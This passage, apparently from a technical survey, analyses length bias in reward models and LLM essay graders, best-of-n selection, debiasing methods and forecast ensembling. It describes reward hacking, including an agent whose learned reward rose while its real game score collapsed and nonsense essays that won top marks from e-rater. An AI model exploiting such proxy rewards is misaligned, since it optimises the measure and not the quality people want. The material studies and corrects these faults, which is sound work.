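| Good answers and polished but flawed ones (OffsetBias) | 63.8% | 78.9% |
| Answers with and without planted errors (RM-Bench chat) | 51.9% | 78.3% |

Adding four style features to each of twelve reward models raised accuracy on Arena votes by 0.5 to 3.0 points, so the twelve models had discarded a little of the information style gives about votes. The gain was smallest for the models trained on the most comparisons. For the model in the table, the same features added 26 points on RM-Bench chat, so how much a reward model discards depends heavily on which answers are in the test.

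*WorldPM* doesn't report how well style does alone, which one needs to know to measure the reward's own contribution. The rewards probably add something on Arena, where Mukherjee and Sitaram's length rule was right 59% of the time, but on RM-Bench chat, style may account for nearly all of their performance.

The full RM-Bench benchmark separates correctness from style by writing each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B picked the correct answer 70.6% of the time when the styles matched, so it has information beyond these styles. Its accuracy was 87.6% when the correct answer had the more elaborate style but only 42.4% when the wrong answer did, so in the latter case style outweighed correctness more often than not.

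Some newer reward models have the opposite fault and penalize longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) paired wrong answers to school math problems with correct ones of similar length, and then with padded versions of the correct ones that averaged 477 words. Padding made an older reward model much more likely to choose the correct answer, but it made several recent models less likely to do so. The developers of those recent models had curated the training data to remove a preference for length. In Hou and colleagues' study of scientific answers, the one judge trained as a reward model had a negligible preference for length.

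### What selection does to the test

The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest reward. Suppose a developer does this with 16 answers. As in the earlier judge example, the reward is Q + L, where quality Q and length L are independent and each have a variance of 1. Here we also assume that both are normally distributed.

The highest of 16 normal draws averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The reward has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of 16 rewards averages 2.50. Quality and length contribute equally, so each rises by 1.25. Choosing by reward minus length would raise quality by 1.77 and leave length unchanged.

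Selection also changes what a test would find. The table compares random answers with the winners from many questions.

| Variance in quality explained by | Random answers | Best of 16 by reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 50% | 23% |
| Length alone | 0% | 30% |
| Reward and length together | 100% | 100% |

Among the winning answers, length predicts quality better than the reward does, and longer answers tend to be worse. An answer can win by being either very good or very long, so a very long winner doesn't have to be good.

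If the distributions are normal, choosing the answer with the highest reward out of 16 raises any feature by an average of 1.77 standard deviations times its correlation with the reward among answers to the same question. For the WebGPT reward model, where length has a correlation of 0.72 with the reward, length would rise by about 1.3 standard deviations. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model chose among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts and picked the longest 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The paper reasonably concludes that length isn't the dominant factor, but selection still favored longer answers.

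In this example, Q = R − L for every answer, where R is the reward and L is the length, so the regression weights on reward and length stay at 1 and −1 after selection. Real relationships are only approximate. If extra detail helps up to 300 words and bores people after that, a weight estimated on short answers will be wrong for long ones. Training may also exploit features that hardly varied in the test or that nobody measured. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as well as length.

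Reinforcement learning can go further than selection because it isn't limited to answers the starting model was likely to write. In an early demonstration, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) froze a fully trained reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's reward from the model kept rising while its game score collapsed.

### Removing length from the reward

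Fein and colleagues remove length information from the reward model's internal activations. They average the activations for padded and concise correct answers, call the difference between the two averages a "length direction", and delete that component before the model computes its reward. On a general benchmark, the older model's correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

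Fein and colleagues also retested the correction by choosing the best of 64 answers to new math problems. The average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of chosen answers that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. This small gain is unsurprising because the correlation was already weak. On open-ended prompts, the correction improved length-controlled win rates for four of the five models, but they computed a new length direction from such prompts instead of reusing the one from math.

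Another remedy is to change the training pairs. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until, for any given difference in length, the preferred answer was shorter as often as it was longer. On Stack, the reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, yet the language model trained on it beat the one trained on the original reward in 57% of comparisons, with answers about 40% shorter. The method didn't work on the other datasets. On RLCD, the correlation with length barely changed, and the resulting language model lost to the one trained on the original reward. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was right only 52.6% of the time.

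*Patterning in Practice* keeps all the training pairs but weights them to make the reward model worse on RM-Bench when style favors the correct answer and better when style favors the wrong one. Accuracy fell by 14.0 points in the first case and rose by 14.2 in the second. It fell by 1.5 points when styles matched, so the reweighting reduced the influence of style without adding information about correctness. The score on a separate benchmark fell by 1.4 points, which is a more independent result because the weights were derived from losses on RM-Bench.

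A third approach adds training pairs whose answers differ mainly in one feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers to add padding, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Further training on pairs in which the rewritten answer was labelled worse cut the reward models' disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. But that label is doubtful for lists, because people, like the reward models, usually preferred the version with lists.

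### When length is worth keeping

Like the length correction for judges, all these remedies can remove useful detail. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes its own remedy but notes that users sometimes explicitly ask for long answers. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), whose answers were written to different levels of quality, the longer answer was better in 99.3% of comparisons, so a reward model stripped of everything related to length could hardly tell those answers apart.

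In the best-of-16 example, suppose people value Q + ½L, so that length counts half as much for them as it does in the reward.

| Length component removed from the reward | Rise in what people value |
|---|---|
| None | 1.87 |
| Half | 1.97 |
| All | 1.77 |

Removing the whole length component is worse here than leaving the reward unchanged, as it is whenever length's weight in people's preferences is more than about 0.41 times its weight in the reward. Below that ratio, removing the whole component is better than doing nothing, but removing the right share is better still.

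The right share has to come from human choices, and it varies. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that people still tended to prefer the longer of two answers when both came from the same model, which is the comparison that matters for selection. In Fradkin and colleagues' data, answers one standard deviation longer win 60% of the time overall and 66% on some kinds of prompt.

### Refitting on the new answers

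*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows why more data from the starting model doesn't solve the problem. When a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, fitting it produces the best approximation for the answers in the fitting data. Even with unlimited comparisons, that is generally not the best approximation for the answers the language model produces later in training.

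Their remedy needs no new human labels. They pause training, refit the reward model with more weight on old answers that the trained model is now more likely to write, then resume. After two refits, a small summarization model beat reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% under standard training. A larger reward model judged these comparisons in place of human raters.

Refitting accounts for only part of that gain. The method also measures drift from the latest stage of training rather than from the original model, so the model can move further. In a comparison with one run per method, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and refitting brought it to 71.7%. Ackermann and colleagues had to make the weights almost equal to keep the estimates stable, so the refitted reward model only partly reflects the new answers.

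Ordinary benchmarks can still help developers choose a reward model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its accuracy scores correlate highly with results after selection and training. But a good ranking doesn't show how much information a given reward model still adds beyond length after training. To measure that, researchers need to collect new human choices between the trained model's own answers and regress those choices on reward and length together.

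Developers should collect those choices before training has gone too far. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that errors in the reward become hard to correct once the model stops producing varied answers. The regression needs both long and short answers, so developers may also have to add answers from the starting model.

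## Automated graders: beyond essay length and the writer's average

When language models mark school essays, their marks add information beyond essay length, but in the best available test, length adds even more information beyond the marks. Another strong baseline is the average quality of the writer's answers. It can account for nearly all of a grader's agreement with human marks, and studies that report only overall agreement cannot show whether it does.

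### The dispute over e-rater

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American company behind the TOEFL English test, has used a program called e-rater to mark essays since 1999. The program measures features of the text, such as its rate of grammatical errors, and combines them using weights fitted to human marks. In 1999 Burstein and Chodorow reported that e-rater agreed with human readers about 92% of the time, as often as the readers agreed with each other. The designers had left out direct measures of length, although they knew that length correlates highly with human marks.

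Essay length can affect an automated score even when it isn't an input, because other features can act as proxies for it. In *Beyond Essay Length*, Chodorow and Burstein (2004) measured how much of the variation in human marks on TOEFL essays e-rater explained beyond what length predicted. This is an encompassing test, though they don't call it that. An early version, e-rater99, added little to length. The later e-rater01 added significantly more and depended less on length, because it relied more on topical content and vocabulary. Burstein worked for ETS, so the e-rater99 result is more credible because it went against her employer's interest.

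Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, acknowledged that marking by length alone agrees with human marks almost as well as a second human does, and wrote, "Clearly, such a system is not valid." For the new version, they divided error counts by the number of words to make these features less dependent on length. But two other features were based on the number of elements in the essay's argument, such as main points, and the average length of those elements, and multiplying the two gives roughly the length of the essay. Attali (2007), in *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays*, found that weighting all the features equally kept the scores as reliable and significantly lowered their correlation with length.

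Les Perelman, a writing scholar at MIT, argued in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* (2012) that automated scores are largely a function of length. In his data, length explains 40 to 60% of the variance in marks when students have 25 minutes to write, about 20% when they have an hour, and 10% or less when they have 72 hours. These figures measure how strong the baseline is, but not what e-rater adds to it. Chodorow and Burstein's results are better evidence of that, and they suggest that Perelman's claim fits e-rater99 but is overstated for e-rater01. His figures also show that a result from 25-minute essays may not hold for coursework, where length predicts much less.

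Perelman later tried to show that e-rater ignores meaning. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) describes a program he built with three students to write nonsense essays. On ETS's practice site for the GRE, a graduate admissions test, e-rater gave 16 of 38 such essays the top mark of 6, and 14 of those 16 were 950 to 999 words long. ETS responded with a filter, which Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) describe in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. Perelman replied that no student could run his program during an exam, but that coaches can teach students to pad their essays and memorize rare words.

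A regression on ordinary essays cannot settle this argument, because most of the writers were trying to write well. A grader, like a reward model, may add information about ordinary essays but stop adding it once people write for the score.

### Language models as graders

Most research on language-model graders measures agreement. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) reviews this work and uses its most common measure, the quadratic weighted kappa:

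kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the two sets of marks)/(the average expected if the marks were paired at random)

Identical marks give a kappa of 1, and random pairing gives 0 on average. Unlike the free weights in FE(1), kappa penalizes a grader for using the scale differently from people. If a grader has the same average mark as people, but each of its marks is only half as far from that average as the human mark, its kappa is 0.8, even though doubling those distances would make the agreement perfect.

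Some studies report only agreement between models and human graders. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) found mostly low and insignificant correlations between model and human marks on individual criteria for university essays. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) focuses on agreement and bias but also reports correlations with length. On ASAP 2.0, a set of argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, length correlated at 0.71 with human marks and 0.47 with marks from Llama 3.1 70B. The model's marks therefore follow length less closely than human marks do, but these two correlations are not enough to tell whether the model's marks add information beyond length.

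Rangel and Davalos (2026) come much closer to a full encompassing test in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*. They had 18 open-weight models mark 1,000 ASAP 2.0 essays from 1 to 6, using the official marking guide. The best model, GLM-5.2, had a kappa of 0.604, below the 0.70 usually required for automated scoring. Part of the problem was that the models' marks were bunched too closely together, with 97% of them at 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human marks.

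To correct the scale, they regressed the human marks on the logarithm of essay length and the average mark from the three best models, leaving both weights free. They then chose cut-points to turn the result back into whole marks. They fitted each version to 100 human-marked essays, and the table shows the resulting kappas on other essays.

| Predictor | Kappa with human marks |
|---|---|
| Three best models | 0.621 |
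| Length | 0.688 |
| Three best models and length | 0.758 |
| A second human reader (full dataset) | 0.745 |

Adding the models' marks to essay length raises kappa by 0.070, and adding length to the models' marks raises it by 0.137, so neither encompasses the other. In one fit, doubling an essay's length while holding the models' marks fixed raised its predicted mark by almost a full point.

The correlations for a typical single model agree with this. Length had a rank correlation of 0.73 with human marks, and the median model's marks had a rank correlation of 0.53 with human marks and 0.42 with length. By the formula used earlier for judges, length alone explains 53% of the variance in the ranks of the human marks, and adding such a model's marks raises this to 59%. The model's marks alone explain 28%, and adding length raises that by 31 points.

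Rangel and Davalos describe the models as insensitive to length, the opposite of the usual complaint about LLM judges. The median model marked the shortest fifth of essays 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth 0.78 points too low. But as with the judges' scores, random error would produce much the same pattern. Human marks correlate with length at 0.73. If a model's marks were the human marks plus enough noise to reduce the correlation between the two to 0.53, the model's marks would correlate with length at 0.53 × 0.73 = 0.39, close to the observed 0.42.

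The result may not hold for the strongest models. Rangel and Davalos also tested four commercial models, but on only 50 essays. Claude Fable 5.1 had a kappa of 0.748 without calibration, with an interval from 0.588 to 0.853. Nobody has reported how much information essay length would add to its marks.

The weight on length also depends on the assignment. When the researchers fitted the combination to six assignments and applied it to a seventh, its kappa averaged 0.74, compared with 0.67 for length alone. For essays on car-free cities, the longest in the sample, length alone had a kappa of only 0.49, and including length made the combination worse than the best uncalibrated model. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length in marks that matter to students, because doing so may reproduce a habit of the human markers that the marking guide does not support, but they recommend reporting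 a length baseline as a check.

### The writer's average

Some writers, human or AI, are consistently better than others. A grader that recognizes a good writer's style can agree well with human marks without distinguishing that writer's better essays from the weaker ones. In this invented example, three students each write four essays, marked out of 10.

| Student | Human marks | Grader's marks |
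|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 2, 4, 2, 4 |
| Ben | 5, 5, 7, 7 | 5, 7, 5, 7 |
| Cara | 8, 8, 10, 10 | 8, 10, 8, 10 |

Over all 12 essays, the grader's marks and the human marks have a correlation and a kappa of 0.86. Within each student's work, the correlation is exactly zero. When the human marks are regressed on the student's average and the grader's mark, the average gets a weight of 1 and the grader's mark gets a weight of 0. The grader's marks alone explain 73% of the variance in the human marks, but they add nothing to the 86% that the students' averages explain.

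The remedy is to compare essays by the same writer. An analyst subtracts each writer's average human mark from that writer's human marks, does the same with the grader's marks, and correlates the two sets of differences. Giving each writer a separate constant in the regression has the same effect. To use the writer's average as a forecast, an analyst must calculate it from earlier essays, because an average that includes the current essay already contains part of the mark to be predicted.

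Chodorow and Burstein found that e-rater01 and human readers showed the same pattern of differences among Spanish, Arabic and Japanese speakers, even with essay length held fixed. This is reassuring about bias between the groups, but it does not replace an encompassing test, because a grader could reproduce the pattern without being able to tell a good essay from a bad one within any group.

Whether the writer's average is the right baseline depends on the purpose of the grading. A teacher who already knows each student's average wants to know which essay went wrong. An admissions test is meant to estimate each writer's average, so Attali and Burstein prefer to check a grader against the same student's essays on other topics. They report that e-rater's scores were significantly more reliable than human marks by this standard. That is good evidence for an admissions test but not for the teacher's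 purpose, because a grader that gave every essay its writer's average would pass the same check perfectly.

### Judges that favor the stronger system

The same problem arises when a judge compares answers from two AI systems. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, studied it with math problems, where solutions are objectively right or wrong. Eight open models judged pairs of solutions, deciding whether both, one or neither was right. When exactly one solution was right, the best judges picked it about 70% to 80% of the time, depending on the problem set.

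Their accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the right solution came from the much stronger system, but was often below 20% when it came from the weaker one.

Always favoring the stronger system is a hard baseline to beat. Suppose system A solves 90% of problems, system B solves 60%, and their errors are independent. Then only A is right on 36% of problems and only B on 6%, so always choosing A gives the right answer on 86% of the problems that exactly one system solves.

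Now suppose a judge picks A 98% of the time when only A is right, and 80% of the time when only B is. The judge has some information, because it picks A more often when A is right. But it chooses correctly in only 87% of cases where only one is right. Using its choices raises the share of problems solved from A's 90% to 90.5%. When Stephan and colleagues used a judge to choose answers, they found similar gains over the better system alone, averaging 0.3 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.9 for Qwen 2.5 14B.

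Ranking the systems is much easier, because small tendencies add up over many questions. A judge can therefore be good enough for a leaderboard but of little use for choosing answers. A judge that picks the better system's answer only 55% of the time will prefer that system overall in about 99% of 500-question tests. In the study, the large judges consistently picked the better system, and the small ones did so for over 90% of pairs.

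Stephan and colleagues suspected that the judges were responding to style. Simple classifiers trained on word choice or on sequences of parts of speech, such as noun followed by verb, correctly predicted 70 to 75% of the verdicts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because always predicting a judge's most common verdict might do nearly as well, and because word choice can also reveal a problem's type and difficulty.

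A cleaner test would use two solutions to the same problem from the same system, one right and one wrong, so that the judge could not rely on the system's reputation. The researchers collected pairs from single systems but left them out of their analysis of how accuracy depends on the gap between systems.

### What a second human marker shows

Human markers disagree, so even an excellent automated grader will not match one person's marks exactly. Having a second person mark the same essays independently shows how much agreement to expect. The comparison is fair only if the automated grader and the second marker are compared against the same marks.

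In 2012 Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner compared nine commercial graders with human readers on eight sets of essays, and newspapers reported that the machines had matched people. Perelman's *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2013) points out that the study compared the readers with each other but the machines with a final mark, which in four of the sets was the higher of the two readers' marks. Suppose an essay falls between a 3 and a 4, and each reader independently gives it either mark with equal probability. The two readers agree half the time, but a machine that always gives a 4 matches the higher mark three quarters of the time.

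In another set, the first reader's mark was the final one, so the machines and the second reader had the same target. For content and style, the second reader matched the first reader's mark exactly on 76% of essays, while the machines ranged from 55% to 70%. According to *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, a report on automated marking for Australia's national school tests, a later analysis by Bennett and Zhang also refuted the claim that the machines were as reliable as people.

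Noise in human marks also hides part of what every predictor contributes. Suppose each mark is the essay's quality, meaning the average that many markers would give, plus that marker's random error. The share of the variance in marks that comes from quality is called the reliability, and it equals the correlation between two such markers. If a predictor explains a share S of the variance in quality, it explains only

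reliability × S

of the variance in one person's marks. The same factor shrinks the contributions of the grader, length and the writer's average, so their order stays the same, but it takes more essays to detect each one.

An automated grader can agree with human marks better than people agree with each other, though Attali and Burstein wrote that none could. If two people's marks correlate at 0.745, a grader that measured quality perfectly would correlate at √0.745 = 0.86 with either person's marks, because only one of the two sets of marks would then contain errors. Rangel and Davalos cite models trained on ASAP 2.0 essays that reached kappas of 0.78 to 0.80, above the 0.745 for two human readers.

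A second marker can also serve as a benchmark for added information. The table gives estimates of what different predictors would add beyond length on ASAP 2.0, where length explains 53% of the variance. The estimates are rough because they rely on treating the human readers' kappa as a correlation and on assuming that both readers' marks are equally related to length.

| Added to length | Further variance explained, in points |
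|---|---|
| A typical open-weight model | 6 |
| A second human marker | 10 |
| A perfect measure of quality | 21 |

The model's 6 points looked small beside length's 53, but a second person would add only 10.

Marking errors also affect whether the models appear to undervalue length. If the reliability is 0.745, a model that weighed length exactly as people do, but made random errors, would give marks that correlate with length at 0.39/0.745 = 0.52. The observed correlation is lower, at 0.42, so the models may undervalue length somewhat after all. The 0.52 estimate is sensitive to the reliability, which would be higher if the dataset's marks combine two readers' views.

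Noise affects comparisons within one writer most. In the example with Ann, Ben and Cara, suppose half the variation within each student's marks is marking error. The reliability over all 12 essays is still 0.93, because most of the variation is between students, but within each student it is 0.5. Even a perfect grader would have a within-student correlation of only 0.71. A low correlation within writers therefore doesn't prove that the grader is bad, and the analyst should calculate the second marker's correlation in the same way.

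Comparing two markers' scores cannot reveal a preference that both markers share. Lee, Gentile and Kantor (2008), in *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL CBT Essays*, found that length largely explained why human ratings of supposedly different qualities of an essay were so highly correlated. If all markers overvalue length, their agreement makes length look like quality, so detecting the problem requires evidence other than the essay marks. Attali and Burstein describe two studies that collected such evidence. In one, automated scores correlated with teachers' judgments and a multiple-choice writing test about as well as human marks did. In the other, which used other indicators of students' writing, e-rater's correlations were somewhat weaker than the human markers'.

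## When ensembling repairs the fault and when it cannot

An ensemble combines several predictions into one by averaging, voting or learned weights. Averaging cancels mistakes that vary between AIs or between runs of the same AI. It doesn't remove mistakes that all the members make, and it cannot supply information that no member uses. Even when the members have different information, a plain average underuses it.

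### The best weights for two forecasts

In 1969 John Bates and Clive Granger worked out how to combine two unbiased forecasts, meaning forecasts whose errors average zero. Let the errors be e₁ and e₂, with variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance σ₁₂. If the second forecast gets a weight of w and the first gets 1 − w, the combined error is (1 − w)e₁ + we₂, and its variance is

(1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)σ₁₂.

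This is smallest when

w = (σ₁² − σ₁₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂).

The denominator is D, the average squared difference between the two forecasts, so this is the FE(2) weight in another form. When the errors are uncorrelated, σ₁₂ is zero and a forecast with half the error variance gets twice the other's weight. Positive correlation between the errors lowers the weight on the less accurate forecast. If its errors are typically 20% larger than the other's, it gets a positive weight only if the correlation is below 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

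In the earlier example, the outcome is x₁ + x₂ + e, the baseline is x₁ and the independent forecaster predicts x₂. Their errors share only e, so the covariance is 1, and the formula gives the independent forecaster a weight of 1/3, as FE(2) did. The noisy copier's error contains all of the baseline's error, so the covariance equals the baseline's error variance and the copier's weight is again zero.

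### What a plain average gains

In 1994 Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published an identity that gives the error of a plain average exactly. If f̄ is the average of the forecasts fₖ, then on any question

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fₖ − y)² − average of (fₖ − f̄)².

The average's squared error equals its members' mean squared error minus their disagreement, which is their mean squared deviation from the average. This follows from writing fₖ − y as (fₖ − f̄) + (f̄ − y), squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross term disappears because deviations from an average sum to zero.

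For two forecasts, the disagreement is D/4. In the bill example, the members' mean score is 0.20 and D is 0.10, so the plain average scores 0.20 − 0.025 = 0.175, as before.

An average forecast never does worse than its members do on average, but it can easily do worse than the best one. With two forecasts, the plain average beats the better one only if D is more than twice the gap between their scores. Giving the less accurate forecast some weight helps whenever D exceeds the gap. For the GPT-4 system that Halawi and colleagues built, D fell between these limits. Giving the system a 20% weight helped, but the identity implies that an equal average would have scored about 0.150, slightly worse than the crowd's 0.149.

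Under the identity, a new member can increase disagreement and still make the average worse, if it raises the mean error by more. Suppose someone averages the price in the bill example with a coin flip that forecasts 0% or 100%. The disagreement term is a large 0.085, but the members' mean score rises to 0.33, so the average scores 0.245. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* makes the same point and cites forecasting data in which a wider spread of estimates went with a larger error in the crowd's average.

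### Copies and separate sources

Suppose K copiers each add their own independent noise, with variance 0.25, to the baseline. Their average has a mean squared error of

1.5 + 0.25/K.

Averaging ten copiers lowers the error from 1.75 to 1.525, but averaging more can never lower it below the baseline's 1.5, because no copier has any information about x₂.

Averaging the baseline with the independent forecaster gives ½x₁ + ½x₂. Its mean squared error is 1.375, which is lower than that of either forecast alone but well above the 1.0 that the right weights achieve. Those weights are both 1, so the average moves only half as far as it should, and doubling it would fix this. The table shows the best multiplier for several averages.

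| Plain average of | Mean squared error | Best multiplier | Error after multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copier | 1.750 | 0.80 | 1.700 |
| Ten copiers | 1.525 | 0.98 | 1.524 |
| Baseline and independent forecaster | 1.375 | 2.00 | 1.000 |
| Ten copiers and independent forecaster | 1.442 | 1.12 | 1.430 |

In the last row, ten of the eleven members are copiers, so the only member with new information gets one-eleventh of the weight in the average. Multiplying the average by a constant cannot correct this, because the weights are wrong relative to each other.

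Probabilities behave the same way. If two calibrated forecasters with separate sources both give 80%, the event may have a 94% chance, as in the earlier example, but their average is still 80%. Moving an average away from 50% to correct for this is called extremizing. It helps when members have different information, but makes the average worse when they copy one another.

### Why estimated weights often lose to a plain average

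Economists have long found that a plain average of forecasts often beats a combination with estimated weights, a result they call the forecast combination puzzle. Error in estimating the weights explains much of it. When two forecasts are combined, using a weight ŵ in place of the best weight w adds D(ŵ − w)² to the mean squared error, where D is the mean squared difference between the forecasts. If the weight is estimated from N past cases, this increase averages about V/N, where V is the mean squared error of the best combination. Each further weight adds about the same amount.

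Suppose the best blend of two AIs has a Brier score of 0.15, D is 0.02 and the right weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Equal weights raise the score by only 0.02 × 0.1² = 0.0002. Estimating the weights from N resolved questions raises it by 0.15/N, so estimation beats equal weights only when N exceeds about 750. In economics, forecasts are usually similar to each other and similarly accurate, and a quarterly series provides only 40 outcomes in a decade.

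Estimating weights is more worthwhile when combining the baseline with the independent forecaster. Estimated weights that sum to one beat the plain average after about 30 cases. If the weights don't have to sum to one, the potential gain is nine times as large and about ten cases are enough. Estimated weights therefore make most sense when the ensemble members differ greatly in accuracy or have different information.

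### Ten runs of one system

The Bridgewater researchers tested several ways of turning ten forecasts from the same system into one. *AIA Forecaster* reports these Brier scores on ForecastBench questions.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Plain average | 0.1140 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| A model picks one of the ten | 0.1191 |
| A model reads all ten and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
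| A model runs new searches to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |
| Plain average, then extremized | 0.1076 |

By the identity, the improvement of 0.0042 from averaging equals the disagreement among the runs, which typically differed from their average by about 6.5 percentage points. If the noise is independent across runs, averaging K runs gives 1 − 1/K of the improvement that unlimited runs would give, so five runs give 80% of it and ten give 90%. Even unlimited runs would bring the score only to about 0.1135. On the liquid markets, the score likewise fell sharply from one run to five and only modestly from five to fifteen.

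A supervising model that reads only the ten forecasts has no information beyond what they contain. It could still help by weighting them better, but it did worse than the plain average. The researchers saw in its reasoning that it gave outlying forecasts too much weight. The model that had to pick a single forecast picked one of the three best 29.7% of the time, about as often as random choice.

The supervisor that runs its own searches can add information. It identifies what the agents disagree about, such as how often similar events occur, and looks it up. Its forecast replaces the average only when it reports high confidence in the change. This improves on the average by 0.0015. Two random choices of single forecasts differed by more than that, scoring 0.1182 and 0.1199, although an average of ten runs varies less than a single forecast. The supervisor's searches may also have found news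 published after the forecast date.

Extremizing helped more than averaging or supervision. The researchers multiplied the log-odds of the average by √3, which turns 80% into 92%. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work giving two reasons why averages may need this correction: forecasters report probabilities too close to 50%, and each has only part of the information. Ten runs of one system can search the same sources, so the first reason probably matters more here.

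The multiplier is a small example of the combination puzzle. The researchers took its value, √3, from a theoretical paper. Fitting the correction to an older set of questions instead gave a score of 0.1104, which was better than no correction but worse than the fixed multiplier. Fitting it to other questions from the same benchmark gave 0.1071, hardly better than the fixed multiplier.

### Mixing different models

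Combining forecasts from different models should help more than combining runs of one model, if the models' errors have different causes. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. They used GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained on other forecasting questions. They scored all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the five models, with at most three from any one model.

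The best team had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. The researchers measured how replaceable each model was by comparing this team with the best team that excluded it. Excluding Grok lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding the specially trained model lowered it by 0.6, and excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok was only third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts were less like the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini made such similar forecasts that either could largely replace the other.

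This is what the theory predicts, but the evidence is weak. Aitchison and colleagues used the same questions to choose the teams and to score them, and they report no confidence intervals. They consider the ranking of the models robust and the effect sizes only indicative. But a loss of 1.7 points is about 0.012 nats per question, and a likelihood gain measured on 113 questions must exceed 0.017 nats to be significant. The two measures are not identical, but the comparison suggests that even the ranking is doubtful and Grok's lead could be luck.

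Peng and colleagues had more data and used ForecastBench to test whether two weaker models together can match a stronger one. They formed 16 overlapping groups of models that had answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. They set aside the most accurate model in each group and tested all 1,121 pairs of the others. They learned the weights for combining the models on half the questions and scored the pairs on the rest.

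| | Learned weights | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that match or beat the group's best model | 28.1% | 6.2% |
| Pairs that match or beat both their members | 95.7% | 65.7% |

Fitting only two weights on about 500 or more questions kept estimation error small, which helps explain why learned weights won so clearly. At least one pair matched or beat the best model in 11 of the 16 groups. But Peng and colleagues found those pairs by looking at the test scores, so a user could not have known in advance which pair to choose. Adding a third member raised the count to 12 groups, and adding a fourth and fifth brought it back to 11.

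Some of the advantage of learned weights may not come from combining information. The weights didn't have to sum to one, so they could lower every probability if the models predicted "yes" too often, though the researchers report that recalibrating single models does not generally explain the gains. Some questions also had several related parts, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities or in only one. The main test split the data at random, so it could fit the weights on one part and score them on another, which makes the learned weights look somewhat better than they would on new events.

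The gains were largest in finance, where the best single models scored between 0.210 and 0.247. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, so a pair of models needed little information to beat the best single model. Pairs did so less often in politics, where the best single models scored between 0.075 and 0.111.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* shows how much of a learned ensemble's success can come from correcting overconfidence. It combined 15 models without search on 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, and fitted the weights on 160 earlier questions.

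| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Plain average of 15 models | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

The plain average was much worse than saying 50% every time. It also ranked the events no better than chance, so an event that happened was no more likely to get a higher probability than one that didn't. The logistic regression ranked them somewhat better than chance, by about two standard errors on a rough calculation, so it probably extracted a little information. But ignoring the models altogether would have given most of the same improvement over the plain average.

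Another formula in the paper supports this reading. It uses only the difference between Gemini Pro's probability and Claude Haiku's, and it scored 0.243, almost as well as the regression on all 15 models. Its form keeps its probabilities between 27% and 73%, which protects it from confident mistakes.

The paper instead emphasizes that the regression gave larger weights to models with unusual errors. The size of a model's weight had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the independence of its errors and −0.08 with its accuracy, and nine of the 15 weights were negative. With only 15 models, the 0.48 correlation is not quite significant. Fitting 15 similar forecasts to 160 outcomes also produces erratic weights, some of them negative by chance.

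### Large crowds of bots

Metaculus tournaments test how an ensemble performs as it grows by admitting weaker members. Metaculus ranks the bots on one set of questions, then compares teams of the best ones with its professionals on another set, so bots that ranked well by luck gain no advantage in the comparison. For yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the probability the bot team gave the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it.

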